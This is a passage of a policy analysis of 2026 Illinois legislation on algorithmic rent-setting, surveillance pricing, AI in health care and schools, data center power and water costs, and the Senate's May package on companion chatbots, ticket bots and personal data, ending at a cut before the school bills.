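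Oak's owner could still earn an extra $1,500 in one month by going back to the lower rent. But the change would soon appear in the shared data, and the program could recommend that Elm's owner match the cut. Both buildings would then earn $6,000 a month less than before, so neither owner has much reason to lower the rent.

The effect depends on enough nearby landlords using the software and charging the rents it recommends. If Oak and Elm competed with 20 buildings that did not use it, they would lose tenants by charging the higher rent. The software may also recommend a lower rent when apartments are vacant. Rents rise for many other reasons too, including a shortage of housing.

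The best-known vendor is RealPage. Its software suggests "parallel price increases", according to a page on a Massachusetts bill, Senator Mike Moore's *An Act relative to preventing algorithmic rent fixing*. Massachusetts and Illinois both joined the US Justice Department in suing the company and several large landlords. In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would restrict the company's use of competitors' current nonpublic data.

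Illinois Democrats have described the harm with different degrees of confidence. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Guzmán cracks down on landlords and AI corporations* (2026) says the platforms are known to cause "artificial, double-digit rent increases". The Illinois General Assembly's *Prohibition of Algorithmics in Rent Act*, a House bill (HB 1427), is more careful in its findings, which refer to lawsuits that "allege" a heightened risk of price fixing and higher rents. This wording fits the evidence better, since a settlement does not establish how much the software raised rents.

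### Two bans on shared rent-setting

Sen. Graciela Guzmán's SB 1996 and Sen. Mike Simmons's SB 3678 would both forbid the arrangement between Oak and Elm. A tenant would no longer have to prove that the owners had agreed on anything, only that they had paid for software that worked in the prohibited way.

SB 1996 and SB 3678 differ mainly on public data. SB 1996 defines coordination as collecting rental data from two or more landlords "or from public databases", processing it by computer and recommending rents or other terms. A landlord could not pay for that service even if all the data came from a public website. SB 3678 applies only to nonpublic information about competitors, including anonymized data. It would also allow reports that summarize existing rents without recommending future ones, as well as research for appraisals and loans.

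Guzmán's bill, SB 1996, would be harder to evade than SB 3678. Under SB 3678, a vendor could switch to using advertised rents and send the same recommendation to every building on the street. But SB 1996 would also cover harmless services. A retired couple renting out one apartment could break the law by paying a small fee for an estimate based on public listings.

SB 1996 is more lenient toward vendors than toward landlords. A landlord would violate it by buying the service, but a vendor would violate it only by helping landlords agree not to compete. SB 3678 would forbid both selling and using the software. Both bills would let tenants sue in court, even if their leases required private arbitration, and under SB 1996 a court could triple their damages.

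Landlords objected to this kind of liability in May, when senators added rent-setting rules to SB 343. Illinois REALTORS argued in its *May 22, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026) that small landlords have no control over algorithms embedded in their software, so the provider should be liable instead of the user. The trade group opposed the amendment and said RealPage itself had offered it.

Its argument is somewhat persuasive against SB 1996, because a landlord could be liable under the bill without knowing where a recommendation came from. It is less persuasive for a company with thousands of apartments, which can ask the vendor whose data the software uses. Landlords also collect the higher rents, and they would have little reason to ask if only the vendor were liable. A law could reasonably excuse small landlords who did not know that their software used competitors' private data.

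### Surveillance pricing

Unlike rent-setting software, which uses information about competitors, surveillance pricing uses information about the customer. Sen. Robert Peters's SB 2255 would ban a store from charging one online shopper $80 for headphones and another $95 for the same pair because the second had searched for them five times that week. The bill would not apply if the store raised the price for everybody because the headphones were selling fast.

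The subcommittee had two versions of Senate Bill 2255 before it in April. The original, the Illinois General Assembly's *Surveillance-Based Price and Wage Discrimination Act* (2025), would also limit the use of surveillance data to set an individual employee's pay. An employer could not, for instance, use purchased data about a nurse's debts to work out how little she would accept. Peters left the wage rules out of a replacement he filed in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2255* (2026).

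The replacement would allow price differences that reflect different costs, discounts for groups such as students and veterans, and offers that any customer could qualify for, such as a coupon for joining a mailing list. Loyalty programs could continue if every member who met the published terms got the same price. But a store could not quietly send a coupon only to customers who had stopped shopping there, so some people would lose a discount.

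Two parts of the replacement go beyond surveillance. It would ban random price differences between online customers, even if the seller knew nothing about them. This may be a response to the grocery delivery company Instacart, which showed shoppers different prices for the same items in tests that it ended in December 2025. The replacement would also ban electronic shelf labels in grocery stores larger than 10,000 square feet. These labels let a store change prices quickly, but everyone in the aisle sees the same price. A store would need cameras or some other way of identifying shoppers to use the labels for individual prices, and the bill already prohibits that.

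Labor leaders and Consumer Reports testified in favor of SB 2255, according to Economic Security Illinois Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Erion Malasi, the group's policy director, said that individual prices were "often higher than what the market would dictate" but gave no figures. The argument about fairness does not depend on prices being higher. A shopper who cannot see what other people pay cannot tell whether a price is good, and comparing stores becomes harder when each one shows every customer a different price.

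Lenders opposed the bill. In an April 9 letter to the subcommittee, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) argued that lenders have to use income, assets and other personal data to judge whether a borrower can repay. It said that lenders who could not charge riskier borrowers more might refuse to lend to them. The association asked for an exemption for financial services.

Some of the letter is mistaken. AFSA complained that the bill did not clearly define "surveillance data" or "automated decision system", but the original text defines both at some length. AFSA also criticized the phrase "continuous, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of information for action", which does not appear in the bill's definition of surveillance data.

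AFSA's point about credit is better. Both versions protect a lender that refuses credit on particular terms because of a consumer report. Neither clearly protects a lender that approves the loan at a higher interest rate, or one that relies on bank records outside the report. Both versions also make an exception for prices that reflect cost, and a lender could argue that expected losses are part of the cost of serving a borrower. AFSA did not mention this exception. Adding a sentence to confirm that the exception covers credit risk would meet most of the lenders' objection without exempting the whole industry.

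The replacement also sets high damages: anyone harmed could recover at least $5,000 for each violation. A grocery app that overcharged 1,000 shoppers by a dollar each could owe $5 million. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, made a similar complaint about HB 5756, a House bill on algorithmic pricing, warning that vague definitions and private suits would invite class actions against local businesses. Smaller damages would frighten businesses less, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover a dollar. Peters refiled the ban on May 21 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 320* (2026).

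Simmons's SB 3027 has the short title "No AI in Health Care Pricing". A rule on that subject could matter even if Peters's SB 2255 passed, because that bill has an exception for insurers. But a complete ban on AI in pricing would treat a program that finds billing errors the same as one that works out how much a sick person can afford.

### AI in clinics

According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, Ventura's SB 2993 would prohibit AI from prescribing medication without oversight by a licensed pharmacist. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot program in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

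The choice of a pharmacist is a little surprising. Pharmacists are trained to catch wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, but a doctor or nurse practitioner usually makes the diagnosis. A pharmacist who reviews an AI's prescription may have no way of telling that it is for the wrong illness. But a pharmacist's review might be enough for renewing a blood pressure drug that a doctor already chose.

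The hospital association warned in its testimony that broad bans could interfere with tools that already prevent injuries, such as alerts about dangerous drug interactions. SB 2993 should not affect those alerts, because they do not prescribe anything. The warning is more relevant to Guzmán's SB 3702, on registered nurses' use of AI, and Stadelman's SB 3601, the Professional AI Oversight Act. If a law required a licensed person to approve every AI output before anyone acted on it, an urgent alert could arrive too late.

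The state's 2025 therapy law, which allows AI to do paperwork but not to make therapeutic decisions on its own, is one model for such bills. The line between the two is harder to draw in a hospital, where the same program may record a patient's temperature, calculate the risk of infection and move the patient up a nurse's list. Human oversight also does little good if an employer disciplines nurses who override the software.

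### Jobs, housing and layoffs

Ventura told the subcommittee that automation was "amplifying bias" in the screening of qualified candidates for jobs, housing and loans, Cutinello reported. Her SB 3364 would require notice in more situations where AI contributes to such decisions, including in housing. The 2024 employment law already required Illinois employers to tell employees about some uses of AI.

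Notice can help a person who suspects discrimination, because a rejected tenant may otherwise never learn that software was involved, but it does not reveal why the software produced a low score. The privacy bills would require an explanation in some cases but would not protect job applicants. An applicant could therefore learn under SB 3364 that AI played a part but have no right under SB 2875 to find out what the AI did.

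The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the 2024 law applies here too. Schweikert reported that the Chamber was still working with the Department of Human Rights on how to implement that law. A second notice requirement would add to the confusion if it used different definitions or took effect before the state had written rules for the first.

Simmons's SB 3571 concerns notice of layoffs linked to AI. It would build on the state's WARN Act, which requires employers with at least 75 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closings. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in 2025.

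Such a rule would be easy to follow but hard to enforce. A company might buy AI software in January, stop hiring in March and lay off 100 people in September when sales fall. Its managers could honestly disagree about whether AI caused the layoffs. They would also have a reason to blame sales if citing AI would bring bad publicity. Employers would not have to report smaller layoffs unless the bill lowered the act's thresholds.

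### Schools and the state study

The Illinois General Assembly lists Ellman's SB 3358 and Sen. Willie Preston's SB 3492 under the same short title, "School Code–Technology Guidance." A 2025 Illinois law already required the State Board of Education to write guidance on AI for schools. Guidance can help a district decide whether students may use a chatbot for an essay or teachers may use one for grading, but a district that ignores it does not necessarily break any law.

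Sen. Robert Martwick's SB 3735 deals with technology rights in education and biometric information. The 2008 biometric law applies to private companies, not public schools, but the School Code requires districts to get a parent's written permission before collecting a student's fingerprints or similar data. Those rules matter more when schools use face recognition at the door or software that tracks students' eyes during online tests than they did when schools mainly used fingerprints to charge for lunch.

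The broad privacy bills could also create a problem for schools. An existing Illinois law protects students' online data and bars education companies from selling it. SB 2875 and SB 3890 would each override that law where they conflicted with it. A company might then claim that the new law let it sell the data until a family opted out. A court could reject that argument, since the company could obey both laws by not selling the data, but the drafters could have avoided the issue by letting the stricter rule prevail.

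SB 2927, also from Simmons, would have the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity study the impact of AI. Unlike the other bills, it would not directly restrict any use of AI. The study could be useful if the department collected its own data on jobs and wages, because employers' layoff notices would provide only some of the information it needs.

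## The data center bills: power, water and who bears the cost

The Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, which would have carried out the AI study under SB 2927, also runs a tax program for data centers. Companies use these buildings full of computers to train and run AI models. Seven of the 47 bills on the April list dealt with data centers or related matters. They would have regulated the buildings' electricity and water use, noise and dealings with local governments, not the AI models themselves.

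### What the centers use and what the state gives them

In *The Illinois legislature chooses data centers over you* (2026), the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network counted more than 4,500 megawatts of "hyperscale" (very large) data centers approved in Illinois in the first part of 2026, which it said was more than Chicago's entire demand. Running at full power all year, those centers would use about 39 million megawatt-hours, roughly 30% of what Illinois customers buy now. Actual use would be lower because developers do not build every approved project and few centers run at full power all the time.

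Hytrek (2026), in *Energy demand in ComEd territory could double by 2040*, reported that electricity demand could double by that year in northern Illinois, where ComEd delivers the power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that data centers would account for up to 72% of the growth in Illinois's demand by 2030 and raise the cost of the electricity system by up to $37 billion. Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition's *ICJC introduces the POWER Act to protect ratepayers from data center impacts* (2026) gives 2025 as the end date for that cost, which must be a misprint, probably for 2050.

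Nobody has a comparable figure for water. The state's Water Use Act of 1983 requires operators of large wells and intakes to report their use, but a data center that buys water from a city is counted only in the city's total. On-site use is also an incomplete measure, since a center that uses almost no water itself may run on electricity from power plants that use a great deal. Witnesses at an April 22 House hearing stressed this link between water and energy, according to ISACo's *Lawmakers Examine Data Center Water Use, Transparency Gaps* (2026).

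Water is a pressing concern in Joliet, where the city council approved a 795-acre data center project this spring. The Illinois State Water Survey has projected that by about 2030 the deep aquifer under Joliet won't be able to meet the city's peak demand, and Joliet plans to switch to Lake Michigan water.

The tax program, which dates from 2019, exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment if they invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 permanent jobs. From 2020 to 2024, the state pledged about $983 million in lifetime tax benefits to 27 centers, or about $36 million each, according to a state report cited in *Lawmakers, stakeholders are ready for summer of data center negotiations* (Hytrek, 2026). Construction provides most of the work. *New data centers could create more than 120K Illinois jobs* (Dougherty and Szalinski, 2026) describes a report that projected 121,000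 jobs, mostly temporary, along with higher electric bills.

### The bills

Sen. Ram Villivalam, a Chicago Democrat, sponsored the most ambitious bill, SB 4016, the POWER Act. Sen. Steve Stadelman's SB 2181 would only have required data centers to report what they use. The table compares the two bills, based on the official summaries in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026) and *Bill Status of SB 2181* (2025) and on Hytrek's reporting.

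| | SB 4016 | SB 2181 |
|---|---|---|
| Centers covered | Hyperscale centers | All data centers in Illinois |
| Energy reports | Yearly, to the Illinois Commerce Commission, which regulates utilities | Yearly, to the Illinois Power Agency, which plans power purchases |
| Water reports | Quarterly, plus a yearly report to the commission | Yearly, to the same agency |
| Payments | Annual fees based on peak demand; the cost of the center's own renewable power | None |
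| Water permits | A permit with a public hearing, renewed every five years | None |
| Local approval | Public notice, a study of cumulative environmental impact and a community benefits agreement; no nondisclosure agreements | No rule |

SB 2181 would have filled part of the gap in the state's data at little cost to the industry. But its yearly reports would have come after a data center opened, when a town could no longer refuse the project. SB 4016's water permit and ban on nondisclosure agreements would have given residents information while they could still act on it.

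SB 4016 also contains a rule that has little to do with data centers. It would require cities and counties to adopt an automated system for approving home solar panels by July 1, 2027, and let people sue those that did not. This may help explain why the counties' association, ISACo, opposed the bill and classed it as a mandate in *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

Ventura's SB 3830, another broad package, would amend the laws on state power purchasing, utilities and water use, including the 1983 act's reporting rules, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3830* (2026). Simmons's SB 3761 had the same short title, "Data Centers–Various". Murphy's SB 3120 concerned data centers and the commerce department, and Rezin's SB 3030 dealt with noise from cryptocurrency mining, which uses similar halls of computers and cooling fans.

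Sen. Chapin Rose, a Republican from Mahomet, introduced SB 4004, the Aquifer Protection Act. The town shares its name with the aquifer that supplies water to much of east-central Illinois.

Ventura and Stadelman both filed amendments that reached the subcommittee on April 29, almost three weeks after the hearings. SB 3830 still had no recorded vote when the Senate extended its deadline to May 22, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3830* (2026). By then Ventura was also a co-sponsor of SB 4016, which had become the main bill under negotiation.

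### How a data center raises a household's bill

ComEd's territory belongs to PJM, a power grid that covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. Ameren Illinois, the main utility farther south, belongs to a neighboring grid called MISO. Both grid operators hold auctions for capacity, which is a commitment by power plant owners to have their plants available when demand peaks. Utilities and other suppliers pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

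The table shows PJM's auction prices for northern Illinois and what they would cost a hypothetical household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand. Actual bills differ, partly because suppliers spread the cost over the year in different ways.

| Year beginning | Price per megawatt per day | Household's cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $28.92 | $1.76 |
| June 2025 | $269.92 | $16.42 |
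| June 2026 | $329.17 | $20.02 |
| June 2027 | $333.44 | $20.28 |

The prices for 2026 and 2027 would have been higher without a cap. Data centers are only part of the reason for the increase. Old plants have closed, and PJM now counts on less power from many of the remaining ones in extreme weather. PJM's independent market monitor attributed to data centers about 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction, which set the 2027 price.

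A data center that pays its full bill can still raise everyone else's, because all the power plants chosen in an auction receive the same price. Suppose homes and businesses in a small region need 900 megawatts, and enough plants offer it for $100 per megawatt per day, so these customers pay $90,000 a day. A data center then adds 100 megawatts of demand, and the only plant left offers it for $300 per megawatt. Every plant now receives $300. The data center pays $30,000 a day, but the other customers' bill rises from $90,000 to $270,000.

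SB 4016 would require data centers to pay for their own renewable energy and the infrastructure to generate it (Hytrek, 2026, *Political will grows for data center regulations*). If the center in the example brought 100 megawatts of dependable new supply, the grid would not need the $300 plant and the price would stay at $100. In return, the developer would get a chance to "skip the line" for a grid connection, as Lydersen put it in *Illinois to data centers*.

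PJM counts only a small part of a solar farm's maximum output as capacity, so the developer would need batteries, wind power or a much larger solar farm. If the data center opened before its new power supply did, other customers would pay the higher price in the meantime.

The bill's annual fees, which would go partly into a "public benefits and affordability" fund, could offset some of the cost. But to fully compensate the other customers in the example, the fees would have to raise $180,000 a day, six times what the center pays for its own capacity. The bill's provisions for new supply are therefore more important than its fees.

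Illinois also cannot control demand in the rest of either grid. Eric Whitfield of Ameren Illinois told a House committee that when demand grows anywhere in MISO, such as in Indiana or Missouri, "our customers are still impacted", according to Capitol City Now's *IL House panel learns about data centers and the energy they use* (2026). The same is true of PJM, which includes Virginia, the largest data center market in the country. Even if SB 4016 worked perfectly, it would protect Illinois households only from demand growth in Illinois.

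PJM's board set out its own plan in January 2026, under pressure from the White House and a group of governors. It proposed a special purchase of new generating capacity and an extension of the price cap. Large new customers could either bring new generation or accept that PJM might cut their power first when supplies ran short. The effect on households will depend largely on who pays for the special purchase. The cap protects households for now, but it gives companies less reason to build power plants.

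The Illinois bill would go further than PJM by requiring the new power to be clean. E&E News' *Illinois coalition proposes ambitious data center regulations* calls this a "first-of-a-kind provision." The requirement would help the state meet its climate goals, but it would also rule out new gas plants, which some developers prefer because they can run at any hour.

### The April testimony

Cutinello listed data centers among the topics of the Senate hearings but reported no testimony on them. More is on record from the House, where Rep. Ann Williams, a Chicago Democrat, chaired hearings on April 8, 15 and 22 about HB 5513, the House version of SB 4016.

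Unions supported building data centers. Mark Poulos represented Operating Engineers Local 150, which has about 25,000 members in three states. According to Shaw Local's *Illinois weighs new data center limits as massive projects reshape towns* (2026), Poulos argued that data centers would be built somewhere and that the question was "whether Illinois is ready to build them here". Portia Gallegos of Joliet Residents for Responsible Growth opposed the 795-acre data center project in Joliet.

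Hillwood and PowerHouse, the developers of the $20 billion Joliet project, promised thousands of construction jobs and long-term revenue. Activists replied that the planning commission and city council had moved the project forward in less than three weeks, as Beecher Local's *Data center regs proposed as $20 billion, 795-acre Joliet project advances* (2026) reported. Ventura, who represents Joliet, said that most constituents did not want the project.

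Whitfield defended how utilities charge large customers, under which "cost causer is the cost payer", and said these customers could help spread the grid's fixed costs over more users (ISACo's *House Committee Examines Data Center Growth, Grid Reliability, and Water Usage Concerns*). This is a reasonable answer on substations and power lines, since a utility can identify the equipment it builds for one customer, but it doesn't address the complaint about capacity prices, which rise for everyone at once.

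Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, testified at every hearing. He warned that Illinois was losing business to Indiana, Wisconsin, Iowa and Missouri. In March he told The Center Square that the state had been among the top five for data center development from 2019 to 2024 but was now declining. Whitfield's testimony strengthens this argument somewhat. If a developer moved a project from Joliet to Indiana, Illinois would lose the jobs and tax revenue, and its households might still pay more for capacity, although they would keep their water and avoid the noise.

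Tietz also objected that SB 4016 singled out data centers when farms and factories have similar effects. He suggested amending the 1983 water act so that all large users had to report, and making the clean energy rule voluntary, with faster grid connections as a reward. The water proposal is arguably better than a rule for data centers alone, because every user affects an aquifer in the same way. The energy proposal is weaker, because data centers account for most of the expected growth in demand, and a developer who declined the reward could still leave other customers paying higher prices.

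Environmental groups had written their priorities into the bill. Jen Walling, who leads the Illinois Environmental Council, expected to give up some of them but told Hytrek in June that she did not yet know what labor or the companies wanted.

### The spring failure and the governor's pause

In his February 18 budget address, before the hearings, Pritzker proposed a two-year halt to new state tax credits for data centers and urged PJM to make large customers pay their fair share, according to Bloomberg's *Pritzker to Halt Data Center Tax Perks as Power Bills Soar* (2026).

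The legislature passed neither the halt nor SB 4016. The sponsors had conceded by May 30 that their bill would not pass that spring (Hytrek, 2026). A group of lawmakers wrote to legislative leaders asking them to pause the tax breaks in the budget instead, calling it "unconscionable" to keep giving public money to large technology companies (Illinois Times). House Speaker Welch said the idea "wasn't even close" to having enough support among House Democrats.

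Formal negotiations never began during the session. Walling blamed the calendar, since there were only four weeks before May when both the House and Senate met. Advocates also complained that Pritzker had not engaged in the talks. Seven in ten residents supported the bill, according to The Daily Yonder's *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations* (2026).

On June 5 Pritzker, acting alone, directed the commerce department to stop processing agreements under the tax program starting July 1, and he published a framework for legislation, according to Miller's *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (2026). "Data centers are asking just too much for too little in return," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). The pause made new projects less profitable, but it did not stop towns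 from approving them or change how anyone pays for electricity.

It also angered unions whose members build the centers. The electricians' union, the IBEW, responded that "no governor is a king". Climate Jobs Illinois, a coalition of labor groups, said developers would go to states with weaker labor and environmental protections.

### From the governor's race to the veto session

The tax breaks became an issue in the governor's race between Pritzker, who was seeking a third term, and the Republican Darren Bailey. The two clashed over both incentives and regulation, according to *Data centers emerging as key issue in Illinois governor’s race* (Dougherty and Szalinski, 2026). In mid-October, Pritzker acknowledged that disagreements remained but expected a bill to be ready for the veto session (Talamonti, 2026, *Disagreement remains over data center legislation*).

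He had some reason for optimism. Williams had pointed out that the state's big energy laws of 2021 and 2025 both failed in the spring and passed later in the year. On November 18, hundreds of supporters came to the Capitol to demand a vote on SB 4016 (Dougherty (2026), in *‘Time is up’*).

No vote took place. Negotiators worked through Thanksgiving week, but by December 2 the talks had broken down and environmental groups were calling for a moratorium on data centers, according to *Data center inaction* (Dougherty, 2026). By then Villivalam was also sponsoring a narrower bill, which environmental advocates dismissed as "skinny".

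Miller (2026), in *Bears get stadium bill, data centers avoid regulation*, attributed the failure to a split among the Democrats' allies. Energy bills in Illinois need agreement between unions, which supply campaigns with money and workers, and environmental groups, which had public support on this issue. At times the two sides seemed farther apart than ever. In the same two weeks, lawmakers passed a stadium bill for the Chicago Bears by large majorities.

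The sponsors have one more chance in the session before the new legislature takes office in January (Gopal, 2026, *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*). Passage will take fewer votes then, because a bill that takes effect immediately will no longer need three-fifths of each chamber. If the two sides still cannot agree, the sponsors will have to start again with a new bill.

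## Eight bills in May: what was kept, dropped and passed

The eight-bill package Senate Democrats announced on May 13, 2026, covered frontier models, chatbots, ticket sales, personal data, rents and schools, but left out data centers. Cunningham told Schweikert that the package came partly from the April hearings and that leaders of the two chambers had met that week to develop a plan. He was "confident" that both chambers would pass bills. When the session ended on June 1, only SB 315 on frontier models and SB 318 on ticket bots, of the eight, had passed both chambers with their original subject.

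### New text under old numbers

None of the eight bill numbers had been on the April list, because the sponsors put their proposals into shell bills. LegiScan's *IL SB0343* shows how this worked for the rent bill. Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 343 on January 24, 2025, under the title "Civil Law-Tech". It cleared committee and second reading by March 20, then sat idle until May 7, 2026. Guzmán filed her rent rules as an amendment on May 11, and the Executive Committee approved them on May 13. The Senate passed the bill on May 21, so landlords and tenants had ten days to read the text before the vote.

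The Senate numbers bills in the order members file them, so the five package bills numbered below SB 343 must be at least as old. SB 415 and SB 416 probably date from about the same time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* also replaces "everything after the enacting clause", which is how lawmakers usually fill a shell. All eight were therefore very likely shells.

Most of the new texts have a clear forerunner on the April list.

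| May bill | Sponsor | Closest April bill | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315, frontier models | Edly-Allen | SB 3312 and SB 3261 | Joins SB 3312's definitions to SB 3261's yearly audit |
| SB 316, companion chatbots | Ellman | SB 3384 | Lets injured people sue |
| SB 317, customer service chatbots | Ventura | SB 2995 | Covers only chat windows |
| SB 318, ticket bots | Stadelman | SB 3602 | Same main aim |
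| SB 340, personal data | Murphy | SB 2875 | Bans the sale of sensitive data instead of requiring consent |
| SB 343, rent-setting software | Guzmán | SB 1996 and SB 3678 | Puts the ban into the state's Antitrust Act |
| SB 415, biometrics in schools | Villa | SB 3735 | Deals with biometrics alone |
| SB 416, AI in grading | Martwick | SB 3735 | Deals with classroom AI alone |

The origin of the two school bills is the least certain. Martwick's SB 3735 covered both technology rights and biometric information, and it seems to have been split into the two bills. But Sen. Karina Villa, a West Chicago Democrat, told Schweikert that she introduced SB 415 because students in her district were worried about their biometric data being captured.

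### What the senators dropped

Most of the 47 April bills had no successor in the package. SB 316 leaves out two rules from Rezin's SB 3368, which would have required a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot and would have locked users out for at least a day after they mentioned suicide. The senators also dropped the design limits and audits for companion chatbots in SB 3262 and the labels for AI-made images in SB 3263.

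They dropped both sides' main liability proposals, Ventura's product liability bill (SB 3502) and Cunningham's liability shield (SB 3444). The package therefore left the general rules on who pays for harm largely unchanged. None of the eight bills would help the retired teacher who lost $80,000 by following a chatbot's advice.

The industry got much of what it had asked for in April. The senators borrowed from other states' laws and dropped SB 3502, the product liability bill that Abbate had attacked. Her testimony may not have been the reason, since the bill also had serious drafting problems. Pensyl had also asked that only the attorney general enforce AI laws, but SB 316 and SB 317 would both let people sue if a violation cost them money.

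Senator Sue Rezin supported the package even though it left out the main ideas of her own bill. In *Senate Passes Legislation Focused on AI Transparency and Consumer Protections*, she said that federal action would be ideal but that states should not wait for it.

### SB 316: companion chatbots

The version of SB 316 that the Senate passed would apply to chatbots designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. To count as a companion, a chatbot would have to remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. An earlier amendment defined companions much more broadly, including systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs". ChatGPT would probably have met that definition. Under the version that passed, OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to ask people how they feel.

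The bill would exempt customer service and business tools, smart speakers, video game characters, navigation systems and narrow educational software. Most of these exemptions have conditions. For instance, a game character would lose its exemption if it could discuss mental health.

A drafting problem might have narrowed the bill much further. The bill describes a companion as a "product" and defines a product as "any tangible object or goods distributed in commerce", plus related services. A talking toy clearly fits that definition, but an app is not tangible, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as goods. The drafters must have meant to cover apps, because they excluded app stores from the duties of an operator. But a company defending a lawsuit would surely argue that the definition leaves apps out.

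Operators, the companies that offer companions to users in Illinois, would have three main duties toward everyone:

- **Respond to signs of suicide or self-harm.** The operator would need reasonable methods for detecting them, would have to refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line, and would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging or describing self-harm.
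- **Tell users that they are talking to a machine.** The notice would appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, in the language the user was speaking. The operator would also have to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from claiming to be human.
- **Publish a description of its protocol**, along with the number of users it had referred to crisis services in the past year.

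The three-hour reminder would affect only very long conversations. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours every night would see only the opening notice. Edly-Allen's SB 3262 would have required a permanent notice on the screen.

Operators would also have to take reasonable measures to prevent sexual material that Illinois law classes as harmful to minors. This duty would apply if the operator knew that a user was under 18 or if it aimed the chatbot at minors. The operator could know a user's age because the user gave it in a chat or because the operator had estimated it for advertising.

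Under SB 316, the attorney general or any county's state's attorney (the local prosecutor) could sue over a pattern of violations. People who suffered actual damage could also sue under the state's consumer fraud law. SB 3384 had left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

The bill would also amend the 2025 therapy law to exempt a chatbot that followed the new rules and did "not provide therapy or psychotherapy services". The exemption would help companies less than it appears to, because they would still have to know whether hours of comforting a distressed user amounted to therapy, a question the 2025 law left open.

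NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed SB 316 in testimony to the House Executive Committee. Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* that the definition would cover workplace software, such as a program that learns a user's preferences. This seems wrong, because the bill exempts business and productivity tools, and a program that merely remembered preferences would not ask unprompted questions about emotions.

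Bos also argued that the rule on knowing a user's age would push companies to collect more personal data. The bill states that the rule does not require operators to start collecting data they do not already have. A cautious company might still collect more, but it could more easily protect itself by collecting less, because it would then know less about its users' ages.

Bos objected at greatest length to a clause that preserves other legal remedies, "including, but not limited to, product liability actions". She wrote that it would expose companies to unlimited liability for behavior that nobody could foresee. But the clause creates no new claim. Families were already bringing product liability suits over chatbots, and they could still do so if the legislature deleted the clause. NetChoice seems to have wanted a rule protecting companies that follow the act from such suits. A company might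 reasonably ask for that in return for accepting new duties, but the duties in SB 316 are modest, and a chatbot could meet them all and still harm a child in some other way.

Bos's argument about enforcement was stronger. Prosecutors in Illinois's 102 counties could interpret phrases such as "reasonable measures" differently. The legislature could have met this objection by giving only the attorney general the right to bring public suits, as SB 3384 would have done.

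### SB 317 and SB 318: customer service and ticket bots

SB 317, a simpler version of SB 2995, would require a business that uses conversational AI in a chat window to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system. It leaves out SB 2995's rules for phone calls, emails and drive-through orders, its right to reach a person, and its broad clause on AI used in selling. Only one senator voted against SB 317.

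SB 318 has little to do with AI, since a simple script can buy tickets faster than a person. According to *Illinois End of Session Report* (2026), it bans using bots, or multiple accounts, email addresses or internet addresses, to exceed a seller's posted ticket limit. It also bans getting around online queues and presale codes. Schweikert reported that the bill would bar resellers from pretending to represent an artist or venue, and would require venues and ticket sellers to disclose how many tickets they were holding back.

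A federal law has banned ticket bots since 2016, but the Federal Trade Commission has brought few cases under it. The Illinois bill gave the state its own ban, and nobody in either chamber voted against it. Pritzker signed it on June 25, making it the first bill in the package to become law.

### SB 340 and SB 343: personal data and rents

Murphy modeled SB 340, like much of SB 2875 in April, on a Minnesota law that took effect in 2025. SB 340 kept SB 2875's opt-outs for targeted advertising, data sales and profiling. Illinois Senate Democrats said it would forbid companies to sell the most sensitive data, even if a consumer had not opted out. SB 2875 would have allowed such sales with consent.

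The Executive Committee approved SB 340 on party lines, but the full Senate passed it eight days later by 54 votes to 3. The removal of the right to sue, which CCIA had welcomed, may have helped win over Republicans. Both the attorney general and state's attorneys could enforce the bill, so a company might still have faced suits from more than one office.

The partisan split over Guzmán's SB 343 continued. The bill would have amended the Antitrust Act to ban competing landlords from coordinating rents through a shared service. Illinois REALTORS objected in its *May 15, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026) that users of the software would be liable even if they did not know how its algorithm worked. The group asked Guzmán to remove that language and said it would try to defeat the bill in the House if it passed the Senate.

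Guzmán replied publicly by focusing on the harm to tenants. "Let's be clear, this is not innovation, this is digital price fixing," she said in the Senate Democrats' release. Her reply addresses landlords who know what the software does, but not the REALTORS' complaint about the owner of a two-flat who doesn't. After the Senate vote, Illinois REALTORS took the complaint to Rep. Maurice West, who was then sponsoring the bill in the House.

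The House never voted on the rent rules. Rep. Thaddeus Jones took over as sponsor on May 27 and filed an amendment the next day that replaced the entire text. The new version lets Cook County and Calumet City use "quick-take" proceedings to acquire certain land for economic development. Quick-take lets a government take possession of property before a court has settled the final price. The House passed this version 75 to 34 on May 31.

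The Senate concurred on June 1 by 51 votes to 6. The bill needed three-fifths of the senators, or 36 votes, because it was to take effect immediately and May had ended. Pritzker signed it on August 7. LegiScan therefore lists SB 343 as passed, though the bill had been used as a shell for the second time and the law contains nothing about rents or software.

No document shows that the REALTORS brought this about. They had said they wanted to stop the bill, and it stopped within a week. But Jones may have needed a bill that had already passed the Senate, and the House sponsors may have given up on the rent rules before he took over the bill.

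### SB 415 and SB 416: cameras and grades in schools

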